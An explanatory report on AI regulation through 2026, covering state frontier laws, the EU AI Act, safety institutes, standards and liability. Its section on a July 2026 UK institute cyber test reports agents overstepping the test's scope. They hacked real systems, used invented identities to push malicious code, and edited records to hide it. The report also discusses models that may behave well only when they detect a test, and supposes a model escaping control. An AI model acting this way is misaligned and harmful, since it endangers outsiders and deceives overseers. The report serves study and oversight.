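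Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In 2026 the legislature repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The new text dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

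Hochul had a point, because a company cannot easily know in advance what a court will call an unreasonable risk, just as British shopkeepers could not tell which horror films a court would find obscene. But instead of removing the ban, legislators could have made it more specific, for example by naming tests that a model had to pass.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, does not use it to judge whether a model is safe. The fine for failing to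 file is $1,000 a day. The office can also write further reporting rules, which could matter more, depending on what they require.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its fines match New York's, and its registration requirement is similar. Incident reporting starts in January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish frameworks until 2028.

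Also from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may make them read these on its premises and may restrict their notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

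An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including following its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the model is safe, and could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak framework. Still, without audits, the attorney general would depend largely on employees and journalists to learn that a company had broken its promises.

### The European rules

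The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, all providers of these models have had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

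These providers must notify the Commission and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must both assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that finds a serious risk must do more than publish its assessment.

The Commission can also request that a provider reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. If the provider refuses, the act lets the Commission fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission has had these enforcement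 powers since August 2026.

Providers can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so even the European rules are less strict than the system for medicines.

| Law | Models or companies covered | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine | Power to stop a release for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk, backed by injunctions |
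| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 15 days | $1 million | None |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission may seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |

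### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company above every threshold operates in all three states and sells its model in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that the model has escaped their control and altered the settings of an insulin pump, killing the patient. They shut the model down, and nobody else is in danger. Because the loss of control caused a death, it counts as a critical safety incident in each state.

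| Authority | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York: the office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m., 4 March |
| Illinois: the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 9 a.m., 4 March |
| European Union: the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 11 March at the latest under the code of practice |
| California: the Office of Emergency Services | 16 March |

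The 11 March deadline comes from the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories up to ten days to report an incident involving a death. If the model were still running and endangering other patients, all three states would also require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on 2 March.

The company may have less time than the table suggests. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If engineers had that evidence at 9 a.m. on Friday 26 February, the Illinois report would be due on Monday morning, just as they confirmed their suspicion. New York's act lists both a reasonable belief and a firm determination as starting points but doesn't specify which prevails. California counts from discovery.

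The incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description of what happened. None of the state acts requires the company to keep the model offline while it investigates, or lets the agency receiving the report order it to. The European Commission could request that the company withdraw the model.

State officials can pass the reports to other parts of government, but the public cannot demand to see them. The next annual summaries are due on 1 January 2028 in California and New York, and a year later in Illinois. Unless someone discloses the death sooner, people might wait ten months to read about it, and the summary would not name the company. If the company missed all three state deadlines and had no earlier violations, it would face at most $3 million in fines.

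### Disclosure more than precaution

Unlike the crackdown on the Mods and Rockers, these laws require companies to change their conduct, carry civil penalties, and mostly impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly require disclosure, and they also require large companies to keep their published promises. But the European duty to mitigate risk is precautionary regulation, and SB 1047's ban on risky releases would have been too.

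The burden of proof remains mostly on governments, and a developer does not have to show that its model is safe. A state attorney general has to prove a violation, and the European Commission has to identify a serious risk before it can require a company to reduce that risk.

The laws make an institution responsible, as Ungar would expect in a dispute about risk. But New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor may be responsible for the harm. After an accident, the developer could blame the business that deployed the model, and that business could blame a supplier or a user, so Ungar's "roulette dynamics" would continue in court.

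Part of California's SB 53 requires companies to do what they were already doing. Legislators noted in the act itself that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. A sceptic could therefore call it, with some justification, the kind of symbolic law that panics often produce. But unlike most of the symbolic laws that sociologists describe, SB 53 is not repressive. It also stops a company from quietly abandoning its framework when a competitor does.

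Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about laws written for "AI" in general mostly doesn't apply to the frontier laws. The three states define AI broadly, but whether a developer is covered depends mainly on the amount of computing power, which the developer can calculate. That makes the threshold clear, though computing power may be a poor measure of danger, as Newsom argued.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

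The European Union has delayed a large part of the AI Act but kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The delayed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or lenders use to assess credit. They require providers to manage risks, document the system and show that it meets the act's requirements before putting it on the market. These requirements are closer to strong precaution than anything the act requires of frontier developers.

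Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. The amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and in the national bodies that would check them. These delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding. But it also banned "nudification" apps.

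Industry's complaints about cost probably explain the postponement better than any change in public fear. The timing doesn't fit the quick end that Goode and Ben-Yehuda expected of a moral panic, because lawmakers relaxed the rules in the same month that AI company employees were calling for ways to slow development. People whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan will wait sixteen months longer for these protections.

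### Washington against the states

In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump instead issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Alston & Bird notes.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration can ask a court to strike one down or ask Congress to pre-empt it, meaning override it with a federal law. The order did not stop New York from amending its act in 2026 or Illinois from passing a stricter one. But the states have prepared for pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply where Congress has pre-empted it, and all three acts let a company comply by following a suitable federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois accepts such a rule only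 if it also requires independent audits.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would override some of the state rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

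The draft would give the government a power that no state now has, but the power would be hard to use because the risk would have to be imminent. That is hard to prove for a danger nobody has seen before. By the time officials could prove that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, an order blocking its release might come too late. The plan Amodei published six weeks later seems stronger because it would not require the risk to be imminent.

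Safety advocates told reporters that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed tougher rules in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that broke this rule would owe at least $1 million a day, so its fine would exceed California's maximum for a violation by the second day.

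Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now the state laws stand, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect before Congress is likely to replace them.

### Are governments obliged to regulate?

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They note that experts disagree about the size of the risk but generally accept that it isn't zero. They argue that precaution, in what amounts to its weak form, is a general principle of international law. Human rights law also requires states to protect life, not just to refrain from taking it. They conclude that these principles together create a duty to regulate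 AI.

The claim about precaution is the most doubtful step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and international tribunals have been cautious. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but the chamber's opinion was advisory and concerned seabed mining.

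Their evidence about the risk also combines two surveys as if they were one. They report that more than a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The 2022 survey asked only whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. The 10 per cent figure comes from another survey, with different respondents.

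Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to regulate does not determine how strict the rules must be, and the United States could point to SB 53 as evidence that it had acted. Druzin and colleagues complain that existing laws do not address AI as an existential threat. That is a little less true since California defined catastrophic risk to include a model's escape from human control, although the definition's threshold of 50 deaths is far short of extinction.

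### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution gives governments no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. Patients may die waiting for a regulator to approve a new medicine, and a country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. Taken literally, a rule against every action that might cause serious harm would stop a government from either approving the medicine or delaying it.

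The objection applies readily to AI, where precaution does not clearly favour a ban on more powerful models. A ban might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay treatments for fatal diseases or, as Amodei fears, let an authoritarian state build the technology first.

Sunstein also explains that people do this because they overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and because a frightening enough outcome can make them ignore how unlikely it is. In a 1999 article, he and the economist Timur Kuran described "availability entrepreneurs", activists who keep a danger in the public eye to win support for regulating it. These activists closely resemble Becker's moral entrepreneurs. On this account, precautionary regulation can result from the same exaggeration that sociologists find in moral panics.

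The easiest reply is to defend only the weak form of precaution, but that form gives little help in choosing between SB 1047 and SB 53. Sunstein accepts it and considers it almost too obvious to need defending.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more ambitious reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would restrict strong precaution to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable but realistic, and people care relatively little about what they would give up by choosing the safest option. In those cases, it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein has himself defended a similar rule for some catastrophes.

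Gardiner's conditions are an answer to Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but they do not settle the argument about AI. Extinction is unacceptable, and nobody has reliable probabilities for it. However, many people care a great deal about the benefits AI might bring, especially if they are ill. People also disagree about which option is safest. Someone who thinks a pause would hand control of the world to a dictatorship will not agree that the worst outcome of a pause is tolerable.

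Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a government should apply the same standard to the remedy as to the threat. If a speculative scenario is enough to justify a ban, an equally speculative scenario about the ban's effects must count against it. If this leaves a government unable to act, it can demand better evidence on both sides until the principle no longer rules out the remedy it recommends. This seems right, and it would exclude many careless arguments for and against regulating AI.

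Because the stakes are so large, even a tiny change in the chance of an AI catastrophe could determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would cause a million deaths by postponing cures, while a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. If only lives counted, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. But a pause that increased the chance by the same amount, by helping a more reckless developer catch up, would be a disaster. Nobody can yet measure effects that small, or even be sure whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

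Sunstein's objection is therefore much stronger against a long moratorium than against the laws legislators have passed. A company loses little time by publishing a framework or reporting a death within 72 hours, and doing so does not deprive patients of medicine. SB 1047 would have fallen in between, since it could have delayed a model, but only if its developer could not reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

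## Government safety institutes and technical standards

Government safety institutes test frontier AI models themselves, whereas California, New York and Illinois leave developers to assess their own. Britain and the United States each founded an institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and both governments have since removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

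### How an institute tests a model

Anyone can test a public model, but an institute needs the developer's consent to test one before its release. At the 2023 summit, several companies committed to government evaluations (techUK, 2024), but nobody could enforce the commitment. Politico reported the following April that several leading companies had still not given the British institute (UK AISI) early access. Cooperation later improved. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

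UK AISI focuses on models likely to match or beat the best ones available. It argues that government evaluators have an advantage because they can use national security information. A private tester may not know, for example, at which steps past attempts to make a biological weapon failed.

Staff then look for dangerous abilities. They may ask a model for help with poisoning someone, or try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. To test hacking ability, they often use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent has to find protected data. Developers may switch off some safety filters for these tests so staff can see the most the model can do.

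The institute reports the results to its own government and to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release. The public learns less. techUK said in 2024 that the British institute would not publish its detailed results and methods, to prevent manipulation.

Finally, staff turn what they learn into guidance. In July 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first joint document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network, too, has dropped "safety" from its name.

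Developers take part in this testing voluntarily and can refuse access or ignore the findings. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that they could usually get round its safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later.

### Britain's institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 under the investor Ian Hogarth. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks on the agenda of that year's summit.

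In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

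Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, but this was only partly true. The criminal misuse team was new, and the government had excluded a type of harm that worries many people. The institute did keep studying whether models might act against their operators' wishes, a risk that exists even without criminal misuse.

At the end of 2026, UK AISI is still a research organisation inside a government department, and it has taken on more work on standards. In September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute will help developers establish best practice, which might later inform formal standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

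### America's institute

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

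The body changed its name again after a directive of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) recounts. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current tasks. They closely resemble the ones that SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, listed in 2025. CAISSI is to:

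- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- help industry write voluntary standards;
- assess foreign systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour;
- represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The first task is compatible with precaution, because testers can demonstrate a risk in a laboratory before it harms anyone. The last task is unrelated to testing, and an agency that argues against regulation abroad may find it awkward to publish results that suggest regulation is needed.

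CAISI is no longer the only tester, because an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation wants independent research centres to check the assessments, since nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

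Officials had completed the framework by early August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. The framework is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### The test of July 2026

In late July 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, was comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models through them a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the start of the misconduct to 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

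Agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

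In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used several invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute conceded that several of the attempts came close to succeeding. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes their failure partly to safeguards, namely human vigilance and platform defences, and partly to agents running out of tokens, the units of text that models process.

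The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored live. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and were too slow to reconsider. These failures do not fully explain the conduct, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

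Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which was that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely. Anthropic's response emphasized the test more than the model.

### The two accounts of October 2026

The institute and Anthropic both published longer investigations on 23 October. The deception would be less alarming if the agent believed its targets were characters in an exercise rather than real people.

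Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute by recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat this behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

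That advice seems right. An agent that easily convinces itself that real people are fictional is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere. But the experiments were simulations, so they can't show exactly what the model believed was real in July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The company was blunter about its model this time, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

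The accounts agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. The second explanation would be a problem for safety institutes, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result reveals little about what it will do for customers. Volkswagen similarly once sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over.

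### What changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of the paused tests. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in cyber tests.

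The institute also began checking past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The review matters because the two published investigations came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

Precautionary testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those models reached the internet because of an error in an outside firm's test environment.

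### How standards work

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. It works as a precaution by getting an organisation to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that safety institutes are well placed to shape standards because they have both technical expertise and the standing of a government body. However, most standards now in use cover how an organisation manages risk rather than what a model may do.

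NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that wanted an AI system to sort X-rays by urgency would put someone in charge (govern) and work out how the system might miss an injury and who would suffer (map). It would then test the system on its own patients' images (measure) and decide whether a radiologist had to check every result (manage).

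The framework doesn't specify how many missed injuries are too many. It is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect or certify anyone who uses it. Legislators can give it some force by citing it in laws. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or a similar framework.

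ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is also voluntary but allows more checking, because a company can hire a certification firm to audit how it manages AI. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The auditors examine a company's procedures and, like those in Illinois, do not decide whether its models are safe.

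The European Union's harmonised standards have more legal weight. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, to translate the AI Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into technical detail. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the Union's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A company that uses another method must show that the method is adequate. This is why late standards helped to delay the high-risk rules.

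Providers assess their own compliance before sale for most of the stand-alone systems on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, such as software that ranks job applicants. Independent assessors check some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. National authorities can investigate later and order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

| Instrument | Who checks | If the result is bad |
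|---|---|---|
| Tests by the British institute or CAISSI | The institute | The developer may release the model anyway |
| NIST framework | Usually nobody | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification firm | The company gets no certificate, or loses it |
| EU rules and harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Mostly the provider, then national authorities | The provider may not lawfully sell the system once the rules apply |

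Standards bodies have not yet settled much of what a frontier developer should do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) criticizes proposals for managing frontier risks that draw on both established standards and developers' own safety frameworks, because they often don't explain how the two relate. The gap matters for state laws such as California's, which requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. That requirement achieves little if the standards don't address the most serious dangers.

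### Ordinary risk work or a drift towards policing?

Testing and standards are meant to change developers' conduct, usually before harm occurs, and no one is imprisoned for failing an evaluation. They therefore seem to be the clearest form of risk management, but only the European high-risk rules are precautionary regulation, because only they impose duties. Elsewhere, an institute has to find a danger and then persuade the developer to act on it.

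The handling of the July incident was also typical of risk management. A person who invented identities to slip malicious code into someone else's software could face prosecution, but in this case the institute rewrote its procedures and the developer studied its model. Blame shifted among the model, the company that trained it and the institute that had left internet access on, much as Ungar would have predicted.

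The turn towards security complicates this. The British institute now works with the Home Office to study how fraudsters and child abusers, who are among the most familiar folk devils, use AI. A government that thinks mainly about malicious users may also stop asking whether the product is fair to everyone else. Britain's decision to leave bias out of the institute's work is some evidence of that.

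Still, researching criminal misuse is different from punishing criminals. Staff who find that a model gives useful advice to fraudsters can ask its developer to improve the safeguards. The malicious user in such a test is imaginary, so nobody becomes a suspect. This is ordinary risk work, and it would be odd to test a model for accidents but not for crimes people already commit with AI.

The findings could later lead to policing. A developer that learns its model helps fraudsters can change the model, or it can watch its customers and close suspicious accounts. The second option is closer to a crackdown, even if a company does it, and some innocent customers will lose their accounts. The institute itself would move towards policing if it began to identify suspects or pass on information about particular users, but neither its 2025 remit nor its account of the July test describes anything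 like that.

The American programme singles out outsiders more clearly. The government chooses trusted partners for early access to powerful models but has published no criteria, so a company left out cannot know why. CAISI's task list also mentions backdoors and covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, but the covert behaviour that the British institute discovered in July came from two American models, and no malicious user had asked for it. Checking foreign software for backdoors is still sensible, and CAISI's researchers have also written about AI agents that cheat on tests.

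## Liability proposals and lawsuits

A company that ignores a safety institute's findings may still have to pay damages if its model later hurts someone. Legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed rules that would make claims for damages easier to win or, in some cases, harder. Families who blame chatbots for a relative's suicide have sued under existing law, as have nine American states.

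### Why the prospect of paying makes a company careful

An injured person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A company that took reasonable care is therefore not liable, however severe the harm.

Under strict liability, victims can claim compensation even from someone who took reasonable precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and rubble from a dynamite blast that hits a passer-by. Strict liability applies in both cases because keeping a tiger and blasting are uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil thinks the law should treat the development of frontier AI in the same way.

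Under product liability law, a claimant must show that a product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but American courts commonly ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design, which is similar to asking whether the maker was careless. Courts award punitive damages in addition to compensation, usually for malicious or reckless conduct.

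All these rules apply after an accident, but a company can anticipate them. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The test prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for the accident saves money by running it. Under negligence law, the company might skip the test if it thought the victims could never prove that a careful developer would have run it. Outsiders know little about what happens in an AI laboratory, and Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists the need to prove negligence as one of the two main weaknesses of current American law.

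Liability also has an advantage over the frontier AI laws and voluntary standards. Legislators do not need to know which precautions work, because a company that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out.

### Europe drops one directive and keeps another

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to meet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. For instance, if a company had broken a safety duty, a court might have presumed that the breach caused what the system did.

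Few governments wanted the AI Liability Directive. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, and some people doubted that AI needed special rules once the other directive covered software. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of the Parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

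IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. This is an odd reason for dropping it, because without the directive claimants depend on 27 national negligence laws that already differ.

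The revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, survived. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Union corrected it in May 2026, so products first sold on 9 December are covered. Product Law Perspective (2026) still gave the old date in August.

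The directive counts software as a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems and extends the rule to software people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. The directive also lightens that burden:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
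- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to rebut the presumption.

Companies are still not liable if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defence could excuse much of the surprising behaviour of AI models. But it also depends on what people knew while the manufacturer still controlled the product, and a company that can update its model usually does control it. A developer that learns of a danger six months after release would therefore find it hard to use this defence.

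Models already on sale stay under the old rules until they are substantially modified. Developers change their models often, so this gap will probably not last long. A more serious gap is that the directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring system gets nothing under it, though the withdrawn directive might have helped them.

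### Bills to widen liability and bills to limit it

The closest American equivalent is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let people sue a developer that was careless in its design or warnings, or that broke an express promise about its product. They could also sue over a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, and the developer would then be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

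In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison is a fair argument against a special exemption for AI, but it is less helpful for proving a defect. A toy car with a loose wheel is defective for every child, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on the user and on everything said earlier in the conversation.

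The bill's definition of AI is very broad. It covers software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to make or facilitate recommendations or decisions, which seems to include a satnav. Critics who object to laws about "AI" in general have a much stronger case against this bill than against the frontier laws.

The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises concerns about fairness and due process. A further problem is that a retroactive rule can compensate victims but cannot change how careful a company was.

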